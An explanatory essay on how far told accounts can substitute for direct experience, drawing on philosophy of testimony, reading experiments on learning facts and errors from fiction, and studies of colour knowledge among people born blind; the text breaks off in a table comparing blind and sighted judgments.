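# Learning from a Told Story and Learning from Experience

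## What is the difference between being told and finding out for oneself?

People learn about the world partly by looking, touching, tasting and trying, and partly from what others tell them. Hardly anyone has checked their own date of birth, the outline of the continents or the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous. Philosophers use the word *testimony* for what people say or write as a source of knowledge, and they have long argued about how much people can learn from it. Psychologists who study learning and reading also study this question, as do researchers who build machines that learn from text.

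A *told account*, or story for short, is any report in words of things the listener has not observed. It may be true or invented (fiction). *Direct experience* is learning by perceiving a thing or acting on it. How far can a story replace direct experience, and why do different listeners learn different things from the same story?

A woman who has just begun to pick mushrooms finds one with a scarlet cap and a white stem under some pines. In one case, a forager points at it and tells her that his cousin ate two of those raw on a dare and spent the evening vomiting. In the other, nobody comes by and she eats one. The flesh burns like pepper, and an hour or so later she has cramps and starts to vomit. The mushroom is *Russula emetica*, commonly called the sickener, and the illness usually passes by itself. Either way, she goes home believing that the red mushroom is poisonous. We can call her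 the listener if she heard the story and the eater if she ate the mushroom.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Both women believe the mushroom is poisonous, but there is more to know about a mushroom than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* starts with a distinction taught in introductory courses between knowing facts (that Ithaca is in New York State), knowing how to do things (play the piano, make a pie), and being acquainted with people and things. For stories and experiences, it helps to narrow acquaintance to knowing what something is like.

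The listener does best at knowing *that* something is so. If the forager is right and she has reason to trust him, she knows the fact once he states it. She may even be better off than the eater, who must work out from one meal and one evening of illness that the mushroom was to blame and not the milk. The forager may be drawing on the experience of a whole village.

Knowing *how* to do something is different. A useful example would be knowing how to tell the sickener from its relatives. More than a hundred species of *Russula* have red caps, including some that are good to eat, and rain and sun can bleach a sickener to pink or orange. Gilbert Ryle, the British philosopher who made the contrast between knowing how and knowing that famous in 1949, wrote, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this line and gives the example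 of a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells the pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it and now knows a fact about how to swim, but still cannot swim.

Some philosophers, called intellectualists, still hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. They usually reply to the swimming case that the pupil knows the right fact, but not in the practical way a swimmer does, which is tied to movements the swimmer can carry out. Critics find this practical way of knowing a fact obscure, or suspect that it already assumes know-how. Neither side thinks the pupil can swim, which is what matters for stories. But the eater has hardly more know-how than the listener, because being sick once does not train anyone to sort red mushrooms. That takes practice, and some of what people learn through practice is tacit, meaning that they can use it without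 being able to put it fully into words.

The eater plainly knows *what it is like* to have a burning tongue and cramps. The philosopher Naomi Osorio-Kupferblum gives a milder example in *Hearing it rain*. She knows what strawberries taste like but cannot describe it, whereas she has seen durians but has no idea how they taste or smell.

Philosophers disagree about where this knowledge belongs in the textbook scheme. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that it is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, not knowledge of a fact. Others treat it as acquaintance. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, compares two plausible conditions. By the "experience condition", a person knows what something is like only if she has had the experience. By the "answer condition", she knows only if she can answer the question "What is it like?" The conditions are compatible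 but in tension, because people can pass on answers but not experiences. Seumas Miller argues that acquaintance, factual knowledge and know-how are each irreducible to the other two, which intellectualists deny. The three can still be distinguished for practical purposes without settling that dispute, since a person can clearly gain one and lack another.

### What a substitute would have to do

The question "Can a story replace experience?" is therefore too loose to answer. It helps to compare what the listener can do afterwards with what the eater can do. Five comparisons cover most of what people seem to mean by the question.

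| Test | Question | In the mushroom case |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions | Does the listener expect the same things to happen? | Both women expect sickness after a raw meal. Only the eater expects the burn on the tongue, unless the forager mentioned it. |
| Same explanations | Can the listener account for what happens equally well? | Both can blame the mushroom. Neither knows what in it does the harm, and chemists have not settled that either. |
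| Same actions | Does the listener do the same things when it matters? | Both leave scarlet caps alone, the eater perhaps with more conviction. |
| Same recognition | Can the listener pick the thing out when it turns up again? | The listener saw the mushroom while the forager talked. Had she heard the story in town, she would have only his description to go on. |
| Same felt acquaintance | Does the listener know what it is like? | The eater does. The listener has a guess, built from other illnesses. |

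The standard in each case is what the experience would have taught, which may not be much. A story can also meet one standard but not another. A parent who wants a child to leave red mushrooms alone cares about what the child does, and would be glad if the child never learned what else eating them would teach. A doctor needs to predict and explain the effects of eating them, but doesn't need to have felt the cramps.

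The listener might need to recognise either the mushroom or the illness. Cath points out that someone who has never had a panic attack may work out from its typical causes and symptoms that she is having one, while someone who has had them before recognises the feeling itself. Similarly, if the listener one day eats a sickener by mistake, she may work out what is wrong from the cramps and when they started, whereas the eater would already know the feeling. Working it out from signs counts here as recognition, and knowing the feeling counts as felt acquaintance.

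The prediction test is fair to stories because beliefs in words carry expectations about what a person will perceive. This holds even when the forecast concerns a sensation, such as cramps, and the listener has only a sentence to go on. From "people who eat these raw are sick the same evening", the listener can infer that a neighbour who eats one at noon will be ill by supper. If the neighbour is cheerful at midnight, the listener has reason to doubt the forager. Precise forecasts often depend on beliefs of this sort. To predict when the neighbour will fall ill, one needs to know an interval (half an hour to three hours, for the sickener), which is not itself a sensation.

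Words can also fail to connect with anything a listener might see or feel. Suppose the forager had told her only that the mushroom is emetic, and she did not know the word. She could repeat it, learn that botanists once filed the species under *Agaricus emeticus*, and do well in a written quiz without expecting anything in particular to happen to a person who ate one. Her beliefs would be linked only to each other. So it helps to ask, of any story, what the listener now expects and what would surprise her.

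### A difference of degree

The distinction drawn so far between the meal and the story is hard to maintain, and it fails on both sides.

Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell gave the everyday contrast between first-hand and second-hand knowledge a technical form. He said that people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, "without the intermediary of any process of inference or any knowledge of truths". They know other things by description, as people today know Jack the Ripper only as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains that this definition soon departs from common sense. The usual test for acquaintance is whether a person could be in the same state of mind if the thing did not exist. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom and falls ill could have had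 the same experiences in a vivid dream. By that test she is acquainted with redness, burning and nausea, but she only infers the mushroom. Some recent philosophers disagree and hold that perception can acquaint people with physical objects. But even they would have to grant that she did not perceive that the mushroom was poisonous. She inferred it from the taste and from falling ill later that evening.

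What people see also depends on what they already know. Hanson (1958), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe looking at the sun. Kepler believed that the earth goes round the sun, and Tycho that the sun goes round the earth. The same light reaches their eyes, but Hanson thought it an open question whether they see the same thing, since "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball". According to *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), Hanson left this claim vague, and so did the historian of science Thomas Kuhn when he took it up. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, attacked the strongest version, on which no observation is neutral between theories. The main argument for that version is that perception is continuous with thinking, so observation is continuous with theory. Fodor denied the premise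 and proposed a different account of how perception and thinking are related. Some illusions support him. A person who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. A more modest version of the claim survives Fodor's criticism. An expert and a beginner looking at a fresh mushroom cap in good light may see the same patch of scarlet, but the expert sees a *Russula*. At dusk, with a faded cap, what each of them expects to find will have more influence on what they see.

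Much scientific observation also doesn't involve anyone's senses in the way the meal did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* describes a shift in philosophers' focus from human perception towards data from instruments. A laboratory reading of the mushroom's chemistry would differ from both tasting it and hearing a story about it, and somebody would still have to interpret the reading.

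Words reach people through their ears and eyes, like everything else. Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher of language, concludes from this that understanding language is "simply another form of sensory perception of the world", as she puts it in the abstract of *Direct Perception Through Language*. Rain makes one sound on a roof and another on snow, and in her view "It's raining!" is one more sound by which people can hear that it is raining. Millikan (2014) explains her reasoning in *The Language - Thought Partnership*. Under the right conditions, the sentences a person hears vary with the things that prompted them, just as the light that strikes an eye varies with the things that reflect it. Neither link is fully dependable, and she grants that there is far more static in sentences, but she considers the principle the same.

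The objections are good. Pierre Jacob, in *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, compares seeing a cup on a table with hearing from the next room that there is a cup on the table. Someone who sees the cup close up and in good light also sees its shape, size, colour and texture, and where it is in relation to herself, which she needs in order to reach for it. Someone who only hears about it may have no definite expectation about any of these. Osorio-Kupferblum makes a similar point with a dog. When she hears Fido bark, she can tell that he is agitated, that he is hoarse, and that he has sneaked into the kitchen. The sentence "A dog is barking" supports at most one of these beliefs. She adds that hearing the bark enlarges her stock of memories and concepts, while the sentence only draws on that stock.

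The point about richness seems right, and Millikan accepts part of it, but the claim about the stock of concepts goes too far. On Millikan's account, having a concept of a thing involves a rough practical ability to tell when one has met it again, and hearing its name is one way of meeting it. Everyone has some concepts that rest entirely on what other people say. Students learn in an hour scientific concepts that took generations to work out, and once they have the word, they often learn to recognize the thing itself quite easily. The listener who has learned the name "sickener" can connect whatever she finds out next to that name. Words can also convey beliefs that nobody could see or hear to be true, such as Jacob's own example that there is no greatest whole number.

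Even felt acquaintance comes in degrees. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, cites Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote a book on what it is like to go to war, partly for readers who had never been. Cath sorts what such readers might gain, and what people learn from experience itself, into gold, silver and bronze. The eater has gold, because her idea of the illness comes from having had it. A listener who knows only that it involves cramps and vomiting has bronze. If she has been badly seasick and can use that memory to imagine what the forager's cousin felt, she has silver. Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, thinks skilled imaginers can learn a lot this way, and ranks imagination "a close second" to experience as a teacher. An eater whose one meal was twenty years ago may now imagine the illness less accurately than a listener with a vivid imagination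 and a recent stomach bug.

### What the listener brings

In that last case everyone heard the same story, and the listener's past made the difference. Five terms help describe what a person brings to a story or an experience and what then happens to it.

A *concept network* is a person's existing concepts and beliefs and the links between them, which she uses to understand new words. When the forager says "raw", only a listener who links raw food with cooking might wonder whether boiling would make the mushroom safe.

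A *situation model* is the mental picture a listener builds of what a text or speaker describes, partly from the words and partly from what she already knows. The forager never mentioned vomiting, but the listener pictures it because of the bucket. She may also add a kitchen floor and a worried aunt, and these may be wrong.

The other three terms come from probability theory. A *prior* is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. When the woman first saw the scarlet cap, she may have thought it was about as likely to be poisonous as not.

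The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if a given claim were true. When the evidence is a story, it is how probable it is that the speaker would say these words if the claim were true. A forager might well tell her about his cousin if the mushroom is poisonous, but he has little reason to if it is harmless, unless he wants to keep the patch for himself.

The *posterior* is how probable the listener thinks the claim is after considering the evidence. It is higher than the prior when the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. After the forager's story, she therefore thinks the mushroom is very probably poisonous, though she is less sure if she suspects he wants to keep the patch to himself. The eater reasons the same way from her cramps, comparing how probable they would be if the mushroom were poisonous with how probable they would be if it were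 harmless and she had drunk some bad milk.

A person's concept network is distinct from her prior, because what she knows is more than a list of probabilities. Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*. They reject the slogan "theory = prior" and treat a theory as a limit on which explanations a person can consider. For example, an eater who has never heard of a poison that takes an hour to act does not consider the mushroom even as an unlikely cause of her illness, and she throws out the milk instead.

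## When does being told a story give knowledge?

The mushroom picker who heard about the forager's cousin went home with a true belief. It is less obvious that she gained knowledge, since she had never met the man and checked nothing he said. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers think people do gain knowledge this way, and that the debate is mainly about how and when.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two views. Reductionists think a listener's right to believe a report comes from what she has perceived, what she remembers, and what she can infer from these, mainly by generalising from past cases. Anti-reductionists think the report itself gives her a reason to believe it, much as seeing something does.

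### Does trust have to be earned?

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume applied his general view of evidence to testimony. People infer fire from smoke only because they have found the two together. Reports and the events they describe are another such pair, and people believe witnesses only "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between them". If people had very poor memories, no inclination to tell the truth and no shame at being caught in a lie, their reports would give us no reason to believe them, and we know only from experience that people are better than that.

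Listeners should therefore trust testimony to the degree that it has proved reliable. Hume advises trusting witnesses less when they contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in the matter, hesitate, or insist too strongly. A forager protecting a good patch has such an interest. Listeners should also weigh an unusual claim against their own experience. In Hume's example, an Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The accounts were true, but Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", because nothing in his life resembled what they described. So a listener who follows Hume's advice will sometimes reject true accounts.

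The best argument for reductionism is that people clearly ought to trust some speakers more than others. A buyer who believes a used-car dealer as readily as her own mechanic is making a mistake. On Hume's account, she is ignoring what experience teaches about dealers. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argued in the 1980s and 1990s that if trust needed no support, listeners would be entitled to be gullible.

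Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, replied in 1764 that nature gives people two matching tendencies, one to speak the truth and one to believe what they hear. He pointed out that small children trust the most and become less trusting with age, whereas if trust grew out of experience, they would trust least at first, having checked least, and more as they got older. A child who held out for evidence would also never learn to talk, since she has to take her parents' word for what things are called. A follower of Hume can accept that trust begins this way and still deny that this makes it reasonable, since children also take their parents' word that the tooth fairy exists.

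Hume justifies trust in reports by "our observation" that they usually fit the facts. In *Testimony* (1992), the Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked whose observation this is. If it belongs to humanity as a whole, the argument is circular, because any one person knows what other people have observed almost entirely from their reports. If it belongs to each listener alone, the claim is false, because nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what they believe on other people's word. Even the checks rely on reports. Suppose the mushroom picker wants to make sure that the forager showed her a sickener. She compares the cap and stem with a field guide, which is itself another person's report.

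Reductionists have two replies. Fricker argued that a listener need only show that this speaker is reliable on this subject and on this occasion, not that testimony in general is reliable. The mushroom picker can see that the forager carries a knife and a basket, names the trees correctly and seems willing to take time with her. Other reductionists point out that a small sample can support a large generalisation, as in an opinion poll. The picker has checked hundreds of reports about bus times and where the scissors are, and most were right.

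Neither reply fully defends reductionism. The reports a listener has checked are a badly biased sample, because speakers seldom get easily checked things wrong. A man who has been right about the scissors all his life can still be wrong about how long a poison takes to act. When the listener judges that the forager looks sincere and competent, she uses a lot of general knowledge about people, much of which other people told her.

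Coady also argued that reports could not all be false. He imagined visiting a community whose statements bear no relation to the facts. A visitor could never work out what their words meant, or even which of their noises were statements, so it makes no sense to suppose that they are making reports at all. This argument seems sound, but a community can talk accurately about rain and tables and still be unreliable about medicine, as many have been. It therefore gives the mushroom picker little reason to trust what the forager says about mushrooms.

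Coady appears to be right that nobody could build up trust from nothing, and Hume appears to be right about what an adult should do with the trust she already has. In practice, anti-reductionists and reductionists will mostly tell her to believe the same people. They disagree when she knows nothing about the speaker. If she finds an unsigned note on a tree that reads "Don't eat the red ones", an anti-reductionist says she may believe it unless something counts against it. A reductionist says she needs some positive reason to believe it first, though she would be wise to avoid the red ones in the meantime.

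### Can a speaker pass on what she does not know?

Many philosophers also put a condition on the speaker. On the *transmission view*, testimony passes knowledge on but never produces it, so a listener can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote the philosopher Robert Audi: "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". Jennifer Lackey, the view's best-known critic, compares it to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a full bucket without having one.

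One simple counterexample to the transmission view fails. Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian calls the internet company for him and repeats the technician's instructions without understanding them. Rupert fixes his connection, having learned something from Ian that Ian doesn't know. But a defender of the transmission view can say that Ian only relays the words, as a telephone would, and that the technician is the one testifying.

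Lackey's own case is harder to dismiss. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, believes in creationism and thinks the theory of evolution is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she holds her view on faith. But she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and it seems they now know it, as children in other classrooms do. Stella doesn't believe it, and knowing something requires believing it, so the children have learned something from her that she does not know.

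Lackey concludes that listeners learn from a speaker's words and not from the beliefs behind them. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book, calls this the "statement view" and contrasts it with the dominant "belief view". In another review, also titled *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts her conclusion provided that the words are reliable, safe and sensitive. *Safe* means roughly that the words could not easily have been false, and *sensitive* that the speaker would not have said them if they had been. Stella's lesson meets these conditions because she took it from good sources and would have taught something else if the fossil evidence had been different.

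The philosopher Paul Faulkner gave the most natural defence. Stella may not know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but the biologists who wrote her books do, so he weakened the condition to require only that someone earlier in the chain knows. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody earlier in the chain knows. Bella, a creationist researcher, digs up remarkable fossils and writes an accurate report on what they prove by scientific standards, though she does not believe it herself. She shows the report only to Stella, who tells the class.

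Defenders have offered several replies. One is that the fact about *Homo erectus* is in every textbook, so Stella has knowledgeable sources besides Bella. Audi posed a dilemma. If the children rely on Stella alone, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know, but not from testimony alone. However, Lackey's Stella follows the evidence and would not teach just anything, so Audi is describing a different teacher. Sebastian Kletzl proposed that Stella's sentences are short for "biologists say that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. That may be what Stella has in mind, but the children form a belief about their ancestors, not about biologists.

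Carter and Nickel then built a case to avoid all three replies. A physicist whose religion implies that a certain particle does not exist sets up an experiment, expecting to find nothing, and observes the particle. *Nature* sends the paper to the two best-qualified referees, who share the physicist's religion. They repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend publication. None of the three believes that the particle exists. Stella, who now teaches an optional physics course and can choose her topics, teaches the result. Her students seem to know that the particle exists, although nobody who passed on the result knew it. Tyler Burge, who had defended the chain version, gave it up in 2013 because of cases like this.

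A determined defender could still say that people who have replicated a result and signed off on it must believe it at some level, even if they deny it in church. The example is strained, but it shows what the cases have in common. Each chain begins with someone whose evidence, from fossils or detectors, depended on the facts, and each later speaker passed the finding on faithfully. Knowledge can pass through speakers who don't believe the finding, but only if the chain keeps this connection to the facts. A park warden who privately thinks mushroom warnings are nonsense, but reads them out accurately from the mycological society's list, is a better source than a sincere friend who is guessing.

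### Facts in a novel

If getting knowledge from a story depends on whether its words are reliable, a novel can give knowledge too, even though its author vouches for few of its sentences. *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* (Friend, 2006) discusses one example, Gore Vidal's *Lincoln: A Novel* (1984). Vidal tells the story of Abraham Lincoln's presidency through the people around him, including his wife, his secretary John Hay, and David Herold, one of the conspirators in his assassination. Vidal invented some minor characters, shifted the dates of a few events, and made up a past for Herold, about whose early life historians know very little.

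Vidal never puts Lincoln in the same room as an invented character, and he keeps the chronology of Lincoln's activities correct. The narrator reports what Hay and the others are thinking but never what Lincoln is thinking, so the reader has to judge the president by his words and actions. Vidal hired a researcher to catch mistakes, consulted a leading Lincoln scholar, and listed his main inventions in an afterword. Friend takes him at his word that everything else is accurate.

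A reader still needs some skill to find the line. The novel describes the Union general Ulysses S. Grant as having "attractively failed" in the saddle trade. The historian Richard Current objected that Grant had only been an employee and so could not have failed at it. Vidal replied that the remark was an idle thought of Hay's. The sentence is in the narrator's voice but gives Hay's view of Grant, and a reader who doesn't know this convention will take it as a fact about Grant's career.

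Friend draws on psychologists' work on reading to explain how any of this turns into belief. Once a reader has built a situation model, she merges some of it with her general beliefs and keeps the rest apart, as true only in the story. The more inferences she makes while reading, the more she tends to merge. Vidal's method requires many inferences because he gives three people's conflicting opinions of Grant within a page and leaves the reader to decide who is right. She will remember a conclusion she reached herself better than one she was given. Vivid scenes and sympathetic characters also help her remember, but they make her less critical, so they help her learn what is false in the book as well as what is true.

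Readers know that historical novels tend to keep the broad outline of events and alter the details, and they use this as a rule of thumb. When reading Vidal, they may therefore accept that wartime Washington was a swamp but doubt that Lincoln regularly took a laxative called Blue Mass, although both are true. The rule leads them to reject accurate information from Vidal, and it might lead them to accept false information from a sloppier novelist.

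Friend concludes that nobody can say in general whether novels give knowledge. She adopts *reliabilism*, the view that a true belief is knowledge if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and not from luck. So for a novel to give knowledge, the author has to be reliable on the subject and the reader has to be reasonably good at telling which parts are meant as fact. A reader who believes Gore Vidal's *Lincoln* but would believe Jules Verne just as readily is right about Lincoln by luck. "I read it in a novel" is a poor reason to believe something about Lincoln, while "I read it in Vidal's *Lincoln*" is a good one. But Friend grants that she knows this only because she looked into how Vidal worked. The reader's best grounds for trusting the novel are therefore other reports about it, such as the afterword and historians' reviews, much as Hume would have recommended.

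### Wrong answers from short stories

Ordinary readers are not very good at telling true claims from false ones in a story, at least for small facts in realistic stories. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. Readers used the stories' claims in their answers, whether true or false, and did so more after reading a story repeatedly. They were aware of drawing on the stories, but reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment, even when it was an error that people hardly ever made without reading the story.

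Houghton, Poirier and Klin used stories of the same kind in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023), and their results indicate roughly how large the effect is. Seventy-two undergraduates read two stories that together contained 24 facts. A character might say that he wanted to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. Other versions replaced the Pacific with the Atlantic, or said only "the world's largest ocean". The students then took a written test and were told not to guess.

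| What the story said | Students gave the story's wrong answer | Students gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (Pacific) | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| No answer | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| A wrong answer (Atlantic) | 36.5% | 21.2% |

A single true phrase in a story raised the share of right answers by about 21 percentage points, a large gain from a passing remark. A false phrase raised the share of that particular wrong answer by about 32 points. By the reliabilist standard, this is awkward even for the students who learned the truth, since they would apparently have picked up "Atlantic" just as easily. In their defence, psychologists plant errors and most novelists don't. Realistic novels usually get their geography right, so someone who learns it from them usually will too. Learning from stories can therefore be reliable in ordinary reading even if it is unreliable in an experiment.

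Readers were somewhat less likely to repeat the errors of an unreliable narrator. Students repeated 32 per cent of the errors when the narrator of a story was forgetful and careless, and 41 per cent when she had a good memory. The gap widened in a second experiment, with 52 students, in which the story repeatedly mentioned the narrator's expertise or lack of it. Students repeated 39 per cent of the errors when the narrator kept telling them how bad her memory was, and 53 per cent when she was an expert. The narrator's credibility made no difference to how well they remembered the accurate facts.

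Other precautions have limited effect. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as much. Easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, did not help either. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced their reliance on the errors but did not eliminate it. Readers who already know the right answer can still be misled. *More than true or false* describes an experiment in which Fazio and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with plausible errors. Some who had answered correctly the first time gave the story's wrong answer after reading it.

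Labelling a story as fiction may not be enough to change how people read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told some of their 1,742 online readers that a story came from real events and others that it was invented, and found no difference in how the two groups read it. An outlandish setting does seem to make readers more wary. David Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that people absorbed fewer errors from fantasy and science fiction than from stories set in the everyday world. This fits Friend's account, since a reader has less reason to merge a world of dragons with her own. It also means that readers are most likely to be misled by the most lifelike fiction, which is also the fiction they have most to learn from.

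### Stories against essays

Friend's case for Vidal depends partly on the claim that people take in more from a narrative than from an ordinary exposition of the same facts. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants. On average, people understood and remembered stories better than essays, by 0.55 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone with an average score on the stories would outscore about 70 per cent of those who read the essays. The advantage was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for understanding, though that difference could be due to chance.

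This is weaker support for Friend than it looks. A quarrel between friends is an easier subject than plate tectonics, whether it is presented in a story or an essay, and researchers had tried to match the content in only 28 per cent of the comparisons. In those, the estimated advantage for stories was about the same, 0.57, but so uncertain that it is compatible with no advantage. Results also varied enormously between studies, and Mar and colleagues found signs that studies of memory were more likely to be published if they favoured stories. Only four of the studies tested people after a delay, although someone who wants to learn about Lincoln presumably wants to remember it a year later.

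Later experiments that kept the subject matter the same have found small differences, and not always in favour of stories. In *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* (2024), about a thousand people read about flu vaccination either as plain exposition or as an analogy in story form. Those who read the plain version scored slightly higher on knowledge, averaging 0.66 against 0.62. In *It's Easy to Put Oneself in the Shoes of Others* (2023), a school study of geography lessons touching on life in Egypt, personal narratives did better. Pupils who read a factual text averaged 0.47 misconceptions before and 1.88 after, while those who read people's own accounts went only from 0.63 to 0.79. The researchers attributed the gap to the particular texts they used, so it may not apply to narratives in general.

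The closest match is *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 1,309 people the same facts about an imaginary new drug, either as bullet points or as a journalist's account of looking into it for a friend with the disease. They avoided emotional language and balanced the benefits against the risks. Readers of the narrative remembered the facts better by 0.11 of a standard deviation, a fifth of the average advantage that Mar and colleagues reported. They were also more opposed to licensing the drug, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, although they found the narrative no more persuasive than the other readers found the bullet points. The researchers suspect that small differences in wording made the risks stand out.

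## What do people born blind learn about colour from language?

The people in those reading experiments could draw on a lifetime of experience. A student who reads that the Pacific is the world's largest ocean, for example, has probably seen the sea. To find out how much words can teach without such help, researchers need to study people who have heard a lot about something but never perceived it. Researchers can't ethically deprive a child of sight, but some people are born blind and grow up among sighted people, speaking the same language. Congenital blindness (blindness from birth) is therefore a natural experiment, in which chance has changed what people experience but mostly not what they hear from others.

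Colour suits this experiment especially well because it has no counterpart in touch or hearing. People born blind can learn the shape of a cup by handling it, but what they know about colour must come largely from what other people say and what they work out for themselves.

Blindness changes the brain as well as experience, which complicates the comparison. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind. They may even understand difficult sentences better than sighted people do, so they could be unusually good at learning from words.

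The English philosopher John Locke, writing in the late seventeenth century, thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour, as Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. A blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" describes how the petals feel. Locke thought a blind person who had handled other shapes could learn the shape of a new statue from a description, but not its colour.

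Locke was wrong about the marigold, at least as a general rule. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like green. They also make fine distinctions between verbs of seeing. Bedny (2019) quotes a definition of "to notice" explaining that someone could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour. But a defender of Locke could reply that these are only facts about words, and that a person can learn many of them without understanding colour.

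### Bananas, stop signs and imaginary gems

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested what people born blind learn about colour from language. Their three experiments included 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

Blind and sighted participants named a common colour for each of 54things. Some were natural, such as strawberries, and the rest were man-made. Colour serves a purpose for some of the man-made objects, such as stop signs, but not for others, such as books. Blind participants agreed with each other much less than sighted participants did. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did.

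The researchers also asked how likely two things of the same kind were to be the same colour, and blind and sighted participants gave similar answers. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books probably would not. A blind person who isn't sure what colour bananas are can still be confident that two bananas will be the same colour.

To check whether both groups simply think that natural things are more alike in every way, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. This time the pattern reversed, and both groups expected people to use a car in the same way but were less sure about a leaf. So their answers about colour reflected beliefs about colour in particular.

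In the second experiment, participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island. Its people used green gems called "Enlies" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" to spray odourless chemicals in their homes. Participants judged how likely the next gem or device of each kind was to be the same colour. The objects were invented, so nobody could answer from memory. Blind and sighted participants again showed the same pattern. Blind participants had been somewhat less sure than sighted ones that two real natural objects of the same kind would match, but this difference disappeared with the invented objects. This makes sense if sighted people are more confident about the colour of lemons, for example, because they have seen many of them.

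Finally, the researchers asked why things have the colours they do. Coders sorted the answers without knowing which group each came from. For natural things, about a third of each group said it just is that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artifacts whose colour serves no purpose, the most common explanation in both groups was that somebody liked it that way. For artifacts whose colour does serve a purpose, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter said the colour makes the object easier to see.

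Some blind participants reasoned well from a false belief. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), which covers the same research, describes one blind participant who thought that polar bears are black and gave a coherent reason. Such a reason could be that dark fur would absorb more of the sun's heat.

These blind adults were missing many of the facts about colour, but they understood about as well as sighted people which things share a colour and why. Bedny draws the same conclusion in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021): "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts." Locke expected the reverse, that blind people would have facts without understanding. The standard sighted people set is not very high, since a third of them think a carrot just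 is orange. None of this tests whether blind people know what it is like to see orange.

### How colourful is a fairy tale book?

If blind people understand what colours are for, they should be able to use that understanding to work out how something looks. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested this in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) by asking how many colours an object is likely to have. The participants were 19 adults blind from birth, 19 sighted adults and a reference group of 40 other sighted adults.

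The researchers chose 30 pairs of artifacts, with the two objects in each pair roughly the same shape. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting for the other. For example, they paired a fairy tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Participants guessed how many colours each object had before they knew they would have to give reasons, so the request for reasons could not have prompted them to think about function.

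Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and the difference was the same size in both. A separate group of 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. These ratings predicted the blind participants' guesses almost exactly as well as the sighted participants', with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. (A correlation here is 1 if two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

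The blind participants agreed with each other nearly as much as the sighted participants did. But they agreed less with sighted people than sighted people agreed with each other, especially about the differences within pairs. Hauptman and colleagues also gave the task to a text-only version of GPT-4, a *language model*, which is an AI system trained to predict text.

| Whose answers | Agreement on all 60 objects | Agreement on differences within the 30 pairs |
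|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
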